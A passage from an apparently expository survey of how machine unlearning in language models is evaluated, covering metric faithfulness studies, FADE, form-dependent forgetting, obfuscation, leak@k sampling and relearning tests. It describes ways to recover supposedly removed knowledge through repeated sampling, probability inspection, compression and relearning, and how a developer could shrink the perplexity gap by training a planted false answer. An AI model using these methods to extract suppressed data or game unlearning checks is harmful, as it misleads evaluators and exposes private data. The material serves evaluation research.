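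The probability of the paraphrased true answer, taken alone, had a faithfulness of only 0.71, the lowest of all the metrics. The truth ratio, which compares the same paraphrase with a false answer, reached 0.95. The likely reason is that training on any TOFU answers makes sentences in that style more probable, whether or not they are true. Comparing two such sentences removes most of this effect.

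Comparing the forgotten authors with matched authors the model never saw has a similar benefit. One of the membership inference attacks in the test checks whether the loss on the trained answers is lower than the loss on answers about new invented authors. Its faithfulness was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for plain probability, which uses only the loss on the trained answers.

Including the ten models trained on wrong answers may have inflated the truth ratio's results. That training probably made them assign true answers a lower probability, relative to false ones, than an ordinary retain-only model does, so the truth ratio could more easily separate them from the models that had learned the facts. Text overlap would have separated them less easily, because they had learned to write sentences that match the correct answer in almost everything except the fact. The truth ratio's advantage over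 text overlap might be smaller if all the models without the facts were ordinary retain-only models.

Other errors may occur because models trained on the biographies at the lowest learning rate did not learn the facts well. A low truth ratio would then be accurate for those models, but the test would still count it as an error by the metric.

### Compression and relearning

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether each metric's result for an unlearned model still holds after the model changes. They began with about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their usefulness and scored below the threshold that best separated the two reference groups. An evaluator relying on that metric would accept these models as having forgotten. The set of models tested therefore differed between metrics.

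One change was 4-bit compression, or quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Rounding can undo the small changes to the weights that unlearning makes, but it adds no information about the forgotten authors. If a metric rises after compression, it had probably missed some knowledge before. The robustness score is

compression robustness = min(metric before ÷ metric after, 1).

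A metric that rises from 0.20 to 0.25 scores 0.8, and one that stays the same or falls scores 1. (Dorna and colleagues print the fraction the other way up, but only this form penalises a rise, as their explanation requires.)

The other change was relearning, in this case one pass of training on the whole forget set. Any model would learn something from that, so the formula compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model that gets the same training:

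relearning robustness = min(rise in the retain-only model ÷ rise in the unlearned model, 1).

If the truth ratio rises by 0.10 in the retain-only model and by 0.25 in the unlearned one, the score is 0.4. The researchers take an unusually fast rise as a sign that the unlearned model still had knowledge the metric had failed to detect.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and combined robustness, which is itself the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores. One poor result therefore greatly lowers a metric's overall score. The table shows seven of the 12 metrics.

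| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the trained answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Text overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
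| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the ones before.

A robust metric is of little use if it isn't faithful. For example, a metric that gave every model the same score would never change under compression, but it couldn't separate models that learned the facts from models that did not. The probability of the paraphrase did best on relearning but worst on faithfulness.

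### Why extraction strength ranks first

To measure extraction strength, an evaluator gives the model the question and the opening of the trained answer, and lets greedy decoding continue. If the answer has n tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly, then

extraction strength = 1 − k ÷ n.

If each of the ten words in "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" is one token, a model trained to refuse might complete the sentence from "Carmen" alone, which gives a score of 0.9. A retain-only model that guesses "Romance" would need the first nine words, including "Historical", and would score 0.1.

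Supplying the opening of an answer gets past a refusal, much as scoring a supplied answer does. But extraction strength depends on which token is most likely at each step, so it can miss a weaker preference. If unlearning leaves "Historical" slightly less likely than "Romance", the model scores 0.1, the same as the retain-only model. The truth ratio could still detect that "Historical" is more likely than it should be.

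Extraction strength ranks above the truth ratio only because of the relearning test. Without that test, both metrics would have the same harmonic mean of faithfulness and compression robustness, 0.93. The ranking therefore depends on what the truth ratio's relearning score of 0.43 means.

The truth ratio may miss knowledge that relearning then brings back, or many of the models may have been over-unlearned. A model whose truth ratio is well below the retain-only level has further to rise, and it still passes the test as unlearned because the threshold has no lower limit. If over-unlearning is the explanation, the one-sided threshold is partly at fault, since a comparison with a retain-only model would have shown that the value was too low before any relearning. Dorna and colleagues assume that the metric missed the knowledge, but their formula would give a low score in either case.

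Extraction strength had already performed best in 2024, when Wang and colleagues compared five metrics under four kinds of attack. They used two models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods. The attacks were prompts designed to get around refusals, attempts to read answers from the model's middle layers, relearning, and replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones. A good metric's values before and after an attack had to be strongly correlated across the unlearned models, though they did not have to be the same.

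Extraction strength was clearly steadier than perplexity under two of the attacks, relearning and reading from the middle layers, and about as steady under the other two. The test measured the perplexity of the true answer alone, so the result is not evidence about the gap between true and false answers. The test also had no reference models with known training, so it could show that a metric was stable but not that it was accurate.

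Wang and colleagues gave relearning less weight because it can put knowledge back into a model, and they argued that a fair attack should change only the model's behaviour. Dorna and colleagues later compared the rise after relearning with the rise in a retain-only model. This answers part of the objection, because both models receive the same new information.

### A second study with twenty metrics

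Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the evaluation with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (May 2026). They again used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the same 20 authors, and reference groups of 30 models each. They also added their own metric, the unlearning depth score, which tests whether the original model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's internal activations.

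The truth ratio's faithfulness was almost unchanged at 0.947, second only to the new score's 0.971. Exact memorisation and text overlap changed more, falling from 0.90 to 0.82 and from 0.79 to 0.72 respectively. The probability of the paraphrase alone again scored 0.71, so adding a false alternative still improved faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formulas because the originals penalise only increases. Compression can damage a model's writing and so reduce text overlap, whatever the model knows, and the original formula gives that drop a perfect score. Their replacements penalise changes in both directions:

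compression robustness = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (|after| + |before|)

relearning robustness = 1 − |U − R| ÷ (|U| + |R|),

where U is the change in the unlearned model's score and R the change in the retain-only model's. If text overlap drops from 0.4 to 0.2 after compression, the original formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.67. If relearning moves the two models in opposite directions, the new formula gives zero.

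| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning depth score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the trained answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Text overlap | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |

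Among the 12 metrics that both studies tested, the truth ratio fell from third place to ninth, and extraction strength stayed first. The truth ratio's weakness was again the relearning test. Without that test, it ranks first of all 20 metrics, with 0.971 against 0.969 for the unlearning depth score.

The new formula is more lenient than the old one when a metric rises too much, so a doubling after compression scores 0.67 instead of 0.5. Faster relearning in the unlearned models therefore cannot by itself explain why the truth ratio's score fell from 0.43 to 0.234. If every model scored 0.43 under the old formula, each would score 0.60 under the new one. The lower score must come partly from models whose truth ratio rose less than the retain-only model's or moved the other way, or from differences between the two sets of unlearned models.

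Those differences clearly affect the compression results. The score for membership inference from loss rose from 0.48 to 0.935, but the change of formula could have raised it only to about 0.65. Dorna and colleagues compressed only models unlearned at a low learning rate, because compression is most likely to restore knowledge in those. Lee and colleagues also included models unlearned at higher rates. The change in ranking therefore does not isolate the effect of the formula.

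Another weakness of both relearning formulas is that they compare relative changes. If the truth ratio rises by 0.01 in the retain-only model and by 0.08 in the unlearned one, the new formula gives 0.22, although neither model has changed much. An evaluator would need the sizes of the changes to know whether a score of 0.234 reflects a serious failure.

### Models that handle images and text

In *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026), Chen, He and colleagues extended the evaluation to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. They built the reference groups in much the same way and tested 13 metrics. The truth ratio came third overall with a score of 0.896, behind two measures of text overlap.

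This time the truth ratio scored 0.999 for robustness to compression and 0.992 for robustness to relearning, but only 0.814 for faithfulness, so it put nearly one pair of models in five in the wrong order. Seven metrics scored higher on faithfulness, including the probability of the answer, at 0.924. Comparing with false answers therefore did not have the advantage it had in the two text studies.

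The compression figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because Chen and colleagues apply the formula to a score for forgetting instead of a score for knowledge. Suppose a knowledge score on a scale from 0 to 1 doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 after compression. The formula that Dorna and colleagues used would give 0.5. The corresponding forgetting score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, which would give about 0.95, close to 1 even though the apparent knowledge has doubled.

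The models may also have learned too little for a good test. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the original model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks in forget-set sentences, and the retain-only model 12.5%. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 38.8% and 36.7%. The truth ratio ranked the two models in the wrong order, with 0.570 for the original model and 0.452 for the retain-only model on a scale where higher means more forgetting. This is only one pair of models, but it is a basic failure, because the original model had trained on the facts and had not been through any unlearning.

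The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares a model's truth ratios on all the questions with those of a retain-only model, had the highest faithfulness, 0.991. This supports using a retain-only model as the baseline instead of a fixed value. However, the test suits this metric unusually well. The models without the facts are retain-only models or closely related to them, so they should be easy to identify by their similarity to a retain-only model.

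### What the reference models leave out

Both text studies use a small model and invented authors. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks may not reflect how models learn or unlearn in practice. The LLaVA result shows that the truth ratio's faithfulness can fall when the model and the data change, but not which change was responsible.

The AUC also measures how well the gap separates whole models, not how well it detects single facts. Each model's score is an average over the 400 questions about the 20 authors, which reduces the effect of questions where the true answer happens to be unusually likely or unlikely. A faithfulness of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the gap on one question is right 95% of the time. The gap is much weaker evidence of whether a model retains a single fact, such as one home address.

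The reference groups also do not include models that know only some of the facts. Lee and colleagues checked their own score on such models, using a scale where 1 means that the model lacks the facts as completely as a retain-only model does. The score was about 0.15 for a model that had missed a tenth of the forget set and 0.50 for one that had missed half. They did not report the same check for the truth ratio.

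A more serious limitation is that none of the 60 reference models had learned the true facts and then been trained to suppress them. High faithfulness shows that the truth ratio rises when a model learns the facts, but not that it stays high when an unlearning method hides them. Refusal training might leave the ratio almost unchanged, while a method that directly lowers the probability of the true answer could reduce it to the level of a model that never knew the answer. The robustness tests do use unlearned models, but nobody knows how much those models retain, so the tests can only check whether a metric's result changes.

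Researchers could build reference models that contain a known amount of hidden knowledge. They could freeze the weights of a model that has learned the facts and train a small, removable set of extra weights that stops it from giving the answers. Removing the extra weights would restore the original model exactly, so the facts must still be present while those weights are attached. The researchers could then train extra weights in the same way for a retain-only model, which never learned the facts, and check whether the truth ratio separates the two models. None of the three studies that measured faithfulness includes such a pair.

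## How much does the result depend on which answers are scored?

The faithfulness studies scored every model on the same prepared answers, so they could not show how much the wording affected the results. In at least one experiment, the wording made a large difference.

### A better score for a model that still recites

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark from Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is a perfect score and more negative scores are worse. Unlearning improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced trained answers word for word. For example, when asked what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents did, it repeated the sentence from its training data, which describes the father as a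 florist and the mother as a game developer.

Those scores come from TOFU's paraphrased answers. Scoring the trained sentences instead gave a forget quality of −31.05. The paraphrases had become about as likely as under a retain-only model, but the trained sentences were still far more likely than under that model. One likely reason is that gradient ascent has the least effect on firmly memorised tokens.

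The paper gives these scores as base-10 logarithms, which cannot be right for an exact test. Two authors have 40 questions, and the smallest p-value that an exact Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can return for two sets of 40 ratios is

2 ÷ C(80, 40) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²³,

where C(80, 40) is the number of ways to choose 40 items from 80. The base-10 logarithm of this p-value is −22.7, so −31.05 is out of range. With natural logarithms the limit would be −52.3, and all three scores would fit. The researchers may have used natural logarithms, an approximate test or a different number of answers.

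The unlearned model fails TOFU's test on the paraphrases too, whichever base the logarithm uses. A score of −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.000009 in base 10 or 0.007 with natural logarithms, both well below 0.05. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model passing the test while reciting its training data. But the score improved greatly with little real forgetting, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses forget quality to rank methods.

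Scoring only the original wording would bring back the problem of memorised phrasing. The evaluator can avoid this by writing the false answers in the same template as the trained sentence, for example by changing the father's job to baker and the mother's to nurse.

### Letting the models supply the answers

Using more paraphrases would help, but there are countless ways to state a fact. Cho and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no prepared answers, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). For each question, they sample 100 answers from the unlearned model and 100 from a retain-only model, and calculate how likely each model finds the other's answers:

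FADE = average of ln(P_retain ÷ P_unlearned) over the retain-only model's answers + average of ln(P_unlearned ÷ P_retain) over the unlearned model's answers.

FADE is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it has no upper limit. The researchers' practical target is the FADE between retain-only models trained with different random seeds.

One of the questions asks for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" was a likely guess under all three retain-only models, with a total negative log-probability between 0.9 and 1.9. After NPO, the figure was 29.9, so this answer alone had a log ratio of at least 28. The gap was also large in the other direction. A model trained to prefer refusals replied that its understanding did not cover the subject, and this reply had a negative log-probability of 9.9 under that model and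 72.0 under a retain-only one.

None of the five unlearning methods in the study brought FADE close to the target. Under gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose as unlearning went on, so the models moved further from the retain-only model. Inverted hinge loss, which some of the same researchers had developed, achieved nearly perfect forget quality on the task of forgetting 20 authors, but the resulting model answered the question about the father's profession by repeating the word "the".

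The researchers found a similar disagreement in image generators made to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. With two of the methods, a classifier failed to recognise the forgotten style in at least 98% of the images. But these methods also raised FADE from between 84 and 108 before unlearning to between 176 and 342, while two retain-only models differed from each other by less than 2. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retain-only models produced images in a consistent but wrong style. The unlearned models produced images with almost no style, from which an observer could infer what the developer had removed.

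A high FADE shows that an unlearned model differs from a retain-only one, but the difference need not be residual knowledge. A model that declined to answer would have a high FADE whether it had lost all the facts or kept them all.

FADE can also miss a clear preference for the truth. Suppose an unlearned model gives "Historical Fiction" a probability of 0.004 and a retain-only model gives it 0.0005, while the two models give almost the same probability to every other answer. The true genre then adds only (0.004 − 0.0005) × ln 8, or about 0.007, to FADE, and a hundred sampled answers would probably not include it. If the retain-only model also gives "Romance" 0.0005, the unlearned model gives the true genre about eight times the probability of "Romance", which the perplexity gap shows directly. FADE is therefore useful alongside the gap but a poor substitute for it, and it also requires a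 retain-only model.

### When the question or the answer changes form

Unlearning can also fail in the opposite way, by suppressing the trained wording of a fact but not paraphrases of it. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 15 unlearning methods in *Erasing Without Remembering* and argue that this is common. On questions about two TOFU authors, Llama-2-7B gave paraphrased true answers an average probability of 17.5% after refusal training, 10.7% after NPO and 9.5% after gradient ascent.

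Those figures are weak evidence on their own. If the researchers normalised them for length, as they did their other probabilities, the figures describe a typical token rather than a whole sentence. Even a retain-only model gave the trained answers a normalised probability of 15% when the researchers reworded the questions.

The results for ten authors are more informative because they include a retain-only model on every measure. Results for the original questions are also in the 2025 preprint, where the set of tests is called UGBench.

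| Model | Overlap of reply with trained answer | Probability of trained answer | Same, with the question reworded | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 40% | 15% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 73% | 83% | 60% | 0.51 |
| NPO | 71% | 84% | 61% | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 72% | 92% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Refusal training with a retain loss | 37% | 87% | 65% | 0.56 |

These models had forgotten little in any wording, including the trained one, perhaps because the researchers adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models about equally useful. The model in the last row is the most troubling case. Judged by its replies, it had forgotten slightly more than a retain-only model, yet it gave the trained answers almost six times the probability that the retain-only model did, and its truth ratio still favoured the truth more strongly.

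*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) provides clearer evidence that forgetting depends on the form of the question. The researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B forget 200 famous people, then asked for the same facts in four ways. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out letter by letter |
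|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal training, which used question-and-answer pairs, worked best on plain questions. Gradient ascent and NPO, which used ordinary text, carried over well to both kinds of written answer. All three methods did much worse when the answer was an option letter or a string of single characters, because unlearning had never lowered the probability of those tokens.

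The percentages are not strictly comparable, since a model can guess an option letter. The original model gave the correct letter a probability of 71%. With four options, complete forgetting would reduce that to about 25%, a relative fall of 65%, so a fall of 6% is still very small. On another model, Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%, but it also cut the probability by 72% for people the model was supposed to remember, so most of the fall was general damage. These results suggest that a perplexity gap measured on one kind of question may be a poor guide to the gap on another, although Ye and colleagues did not score false answers and so did not measure the gap itself.

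In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested related text, not just rewordings. They lightly trained a model on the forget set, sampled sentences that had become more likely as a result, and altered them to be less similar to the originals. Seven common metrics gave inconsistent results for the forget set and this related text in 61% of cases, mostly because the related text appeared less forgotten. Results counted as inconsistent if the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, which is not a very large difference. The study also had no retain-only model to show how much of the related text would have been likely without training on the forget set.

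### Closing the gap without removing the fact

A developer can make the gap smaller by training the model to give one of the false answers. Suppose a model gives the true answer, "historical fiction", a probability of 0.3 and each of five other genres 0.002, treating each genre as a single token. The gap is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.002), or 5.0. The developer then trains the model to output "romance", which raises that genre's probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

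| False answers scored | Gap after training |
|---|---|
| Romance only | −0.5 |
| All five, arithmetic mean | 1.1 |
| All five, geometric mean | 3.9 |
| The four genres other than romance | 5.0 |

The model still rates historical fiction as 150 times more likely than the other four genres. TOFU's arithmetic mean hides most of this gap because romance dominates the mean. An evaluator can guard against the problem by writing new false answers after unlearning and not showing them to the developer.

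Training on "I don't know" can have a similar effect when the answer begins with the fact, because it lowers the log-probability of the most likely first token the most. Suppose the true genre starts with a probability of 0.8 and a false one with 0.1, and training lowers their natural log-probabilities by 1.6 and 0.2. The ratio between their probabilities drops from 8 to about 2. But the true genre may still be much more likely than the false one if the evaluator supplies an opening such as "The author's main genre is".

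A third approach trains the model to assign equal probability to several answers. This closes the gap between those answers by design, so a small gap on similar questions is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

### Unlearning or obfuscation

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish removing a fact from hiding it. It defines unlearning by the entropy of the model's answers. After unlearning a person's birthplace, for example, the model should be as uncertain about it as a model that never saw the fact. Obfuscation instead adds false or irrelevant facts, which moves probability to a limited number of distractors. The model therefore remains too certain, and it may still give the true answer when a question rules out the distractors.

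Their own method, DF-MCQ, directly trains the model to be uncertain about the person it has to forget. The model writes 20 passages about that person, and the researchers turn these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training, which doesn't require the correct answers, then pushes the model to give all the options equal probability, while a second loss preserves its choices on questions about other people.

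The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and ten people from Wikipedia, tested in pairs. For comparison, it also used an obfuscation method that trains on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's.

| Test | Original model | Swapped names | Flattened options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines an open question | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Picks the right option out of five | 74% | 37% | 19% |
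| Says yes to a true statement | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Says yes to a false statement | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |

The model trained on swapped names answered yes to every yes-or-no question about the person, so those answers don't measure what knowledge survived. Its 37% on multiple choice is better evidence of surviving knowledge, since guessing would give 20%. That score varied widely between people. It was 18% for one pair and 72% for another, which is higher than the original model's 49%.

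Sun and colleagues argue that the easiest way for the flattened model to become uncertain about hundreds of questions at once is to lose the connection between the name and the facts. They note that the model declined to answer open-ended questions, although its training included no refusals. Its answers to yes-or-no questions were also close to chance, even when the questions were about false answers that had not appeared in training.

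That is suggestive, but the model might instead have kept the facts and learned to treat the name as a signal for uncertainty. The multiple-choice result can't settle this, because the model was trained to produce it. The refusal rate isn't independent evidence either, since the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. The yes-or-no answers are the fairest test. The model accepted true statements 12 to 20 percentage points more often than false ones, which could mean some knowledge survived. But there were only 23 true statements, and with another set of false statements the difference shrank to 3 to 8 points.

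Even matching entropy would not show that an unlearned model has forgotten an answer. Suppose a retain-only model wrongly guesses that someone was born in Vienna with a probability of 0.6 and gives four other towns 0.1 each. An unlearned model that gives the true town 0.6 and four others 0.1 each has the same entropy, although it still knows the answer. The perplexity gap would distinguish the two models, because it depends on whether the true or the false answer is more likely. Sun and colleagues did not measure the gap on full answers or train a retain-only model.

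### Does a false belief count as forgetting?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning. They suggest that training on enough different false passages would eventually spread the probability so widely that the fact was gone. Others deliberately use replacement or blurring. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Obfuscation for Model Unlearning*, train on "fuzzy data" to simulate forgetting. Ye and colleagues make a small change to one layer of the model so that it treats one concept as another, for instance Stephen King as Donald Trump, and they count this as unlearning. On Llama-3-8B, the change cut the probability of correct answers by 71% on plain questions and 25% on multiple choice, more than any method they compared it with. For people the model was supposed to remember, the probability fell by only about 3% on both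 kinds of question.

Whether this is acceptable depends on why someone wants the data removed. If the aim is to keep a secret from ordinary users, a wrong answer works as well as a refusal. Jia and colleagues similarly distinguish between reasons for unlearning. They say that for privacy, the model should behave as if it had never trained on the data. For copyright or safety, the aim may be to remove everything the model could have derived from the data, even if a model trained only on the retained data would know some of it from other sources.

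A replaced belief does not meet the retain-only standard, because a model that never saw the data would have no basis for that particular false belief. It can also do harm. After training on swapped names, the model in Sun and colleagues' study described the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach as a former Chancellor of Germany. It also placed Rantzau, the German village where he was born, in New York State, although the village's location was among the facts it was supposed to keep.

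Even for secrecy, the false answer has to protect against more than a direct question. In the genre example, the model outputs "romance", but someone who recognises that as the planted answer can look at the next most likely genre, which is historical fiction.

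## Does the gap show whether the knowledge can be recovered?

Looking up a model's next most likely genre requires access to its probabilities, and most users see only its replies. The perplexity gap measures only whether the model assigns lower perplexity to the true answer than to false ones. Someone who says that a model still "knows" an answer could mean this, that a user can get the answer out of it, or that its weights store the information.

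A model computes its probabilities from its weights and the text it receives, so if an unlearned model reliably favours true answers more than retain-only models do, its weights must still hold some information from the forget set. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the weights may hold information that has no effect on the answers the evaluator scored. How easily a user can extract an answer depends mainly on the answer's own probability rather than on the gap.

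### The same ratio at very different probabilities

In the Montenegro example, the unlearned model gives the true genre a probability of 0.004 and the false one 0.0005. If the true answer has probability p and the model samples each reply independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.004 and 200 replies, that is 55%. Now suppose that a second model makes both answers a million times less likely.

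| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of the false answer | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ratio | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Chance of a true answer in 200 replies | 55% | less than one in a million |
| Replies needed for an even chance | 173 | about 173 million |

The two models have the same truth ratio, but only the first is likely to reveal the answer to a persistent user.

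Even then, the user has to recognise the correct answer, because a single correct reply looks like a lucky guess. In 10,000 replies from the first model, "Historical Fiction" would appear about 40 times and "Romance" about five times, which is a much better clue than a single reply. The ratio therefore matters once a user has enough replies to compare how often each answer appears.

The ratio matters even more to someone who can read the probabilities directly. They can score both genres in either model and find the same 8-to-1 preference, so the second model's tiny probabilities offer no protection.

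### What repeated sampling brings back

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leakage grows with the number of replies. They scored each reply for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k replies. When the score is yes or no, leak@k is the expected share of questions for which at least one of the k replies reveals the answer.

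They sampled 200 replies to each question. If c of n replies leak the answer, the estimate for that question is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible sets of k replies that contain a leak. Using all 200 replies makes the estimate less variable than drawing a single batch of k.

The researchers used TOFU to test a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the trained answer. The table shows results for sampling from the model's full, unmodified probabilities. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, LoUK is another unlearning method, and RULE is the researchers' own method.

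| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retain-only model "leaked" 62% of the answers in 128 replies, although it was never trained on those answers. NPO leaked only 12 percentage points more, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the retain-only model at every number of replies. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. With the retain-only model as the baseline, their TOFU figures support this conclusion for gradient difference and NPO but not for every method they tested.

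One leak@k example, from a second benchmark built from BBC news articles, shows how a lucky guess can count as a leak. The question asks which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the article gave the correct number, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 replies. Leak@k takes the best reply and ignores how many of the others gave wrong numbers, but a user who didn't know the answer would have to choose among all the numbers.

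The TOFU averages also hide large differences between questions. If the retain-only model had a 16.9% chance of revealing each answer in a single reply, 128 replies would almost certainly reveal them all. The actual figure is 62%, so the model guesses some answers often and others almost never. The best method can also depend on the number of replies, since LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in one reply but more in 128.

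Leakage depended heavily on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling at each step to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the researchers drew more replies. More replies don't help if top-p excludes the true answer, as it would in the Montenegro example. The first token of "I don't know" has a probability of at least 0.9 there, so even a top-p of 0.8 would discard every other opening. The true genre would then never appear, even though the perplexity gap would still be 1.04.

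On the news articles, the leakage score for NPO rose from 0.23 with one reply sampled from the full probabilities to 0.94 with 128, and the score for BLUR-NPO rose from 0.12 to 0.79. On WMDP's biology questions, models unlearned with RMU also leaked more as the number of samples grew, but multiple choice is a poor test of this. A model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time.

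RULE repeatedly samples replies from the model during unlearning and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 after 128 replies is far below the retain-only model's. A score this low is useful when the goal is secrecy, but it is also a sign of over-unlearning.

Other changes can bring answers back. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found the methods vulnerable to sampling, altered prompts and compression of the weights.

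### Relearning some facts and testing others

Sampling shows only what a model outputs in its present state. To test what the weights store, researchers train the unlearned model further and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the others, because a model can learn a fact from training even if its weights no longer stored it.

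Retraining a model on some facts to test whether it retains others works only if the facts are independent. Learning when a treaty was signed should not help a model work out when a particular bridge opened. If training on the treaty date also restores the bridge date, the bridge date must have been in the weights already. Unlearning had probably taught the model not to answer such questions in general, and the new training reversed this.

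Deeb and Roger also define removal precisely. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the original model had learned 1949. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the unlearned weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

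Their main tests used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. Their recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training.

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate includes lucky guesses on four-option questions. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, or 82% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

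The results were different for invented people's birth years, which the researchers had taught the model in a brief extra stage. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Those two methods may have removed the knowledge almost completely, because a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31% after the same relearning. TOFU teaches its facts in a similar extra stage, so methods may look better at removing knowledge on TOFU than they would on facts from the first stage. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

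They also built a model that certainly still stored the facts, which the faithfulness studies lacked. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%. Relearning some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. Accuracy on the birth years the model was meant to keep was 82%, so recovery was about as complete as it could be. The experiment measured accuracy, not the perplexity gap.

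A reader of Roger's post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, objected that even if a "magical scalpel" removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, it might leave a hole of just the right shape for a little new training to restore the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the information from the hole, an attacker or the model itself might also be able to work it out. The objection is stronger for a fictional world, where some facts help predict others, than for random birth years, which can't be inferred from one another.

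A model's accuracy on a forgotten subject can recover for reasons other than retained knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised one damaged model's accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, because the training had restored the model's general ability. An evaluator can check for this by also testing the model on unrelated questions.

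A failure to recover the facts is also hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring some would not restore the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, on the TOFU benchmark, retraining on text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten material recovered far more than retraining on text about the same topic. An evaluator who used only same-topic text could wrongly conclude that the facts were gone.

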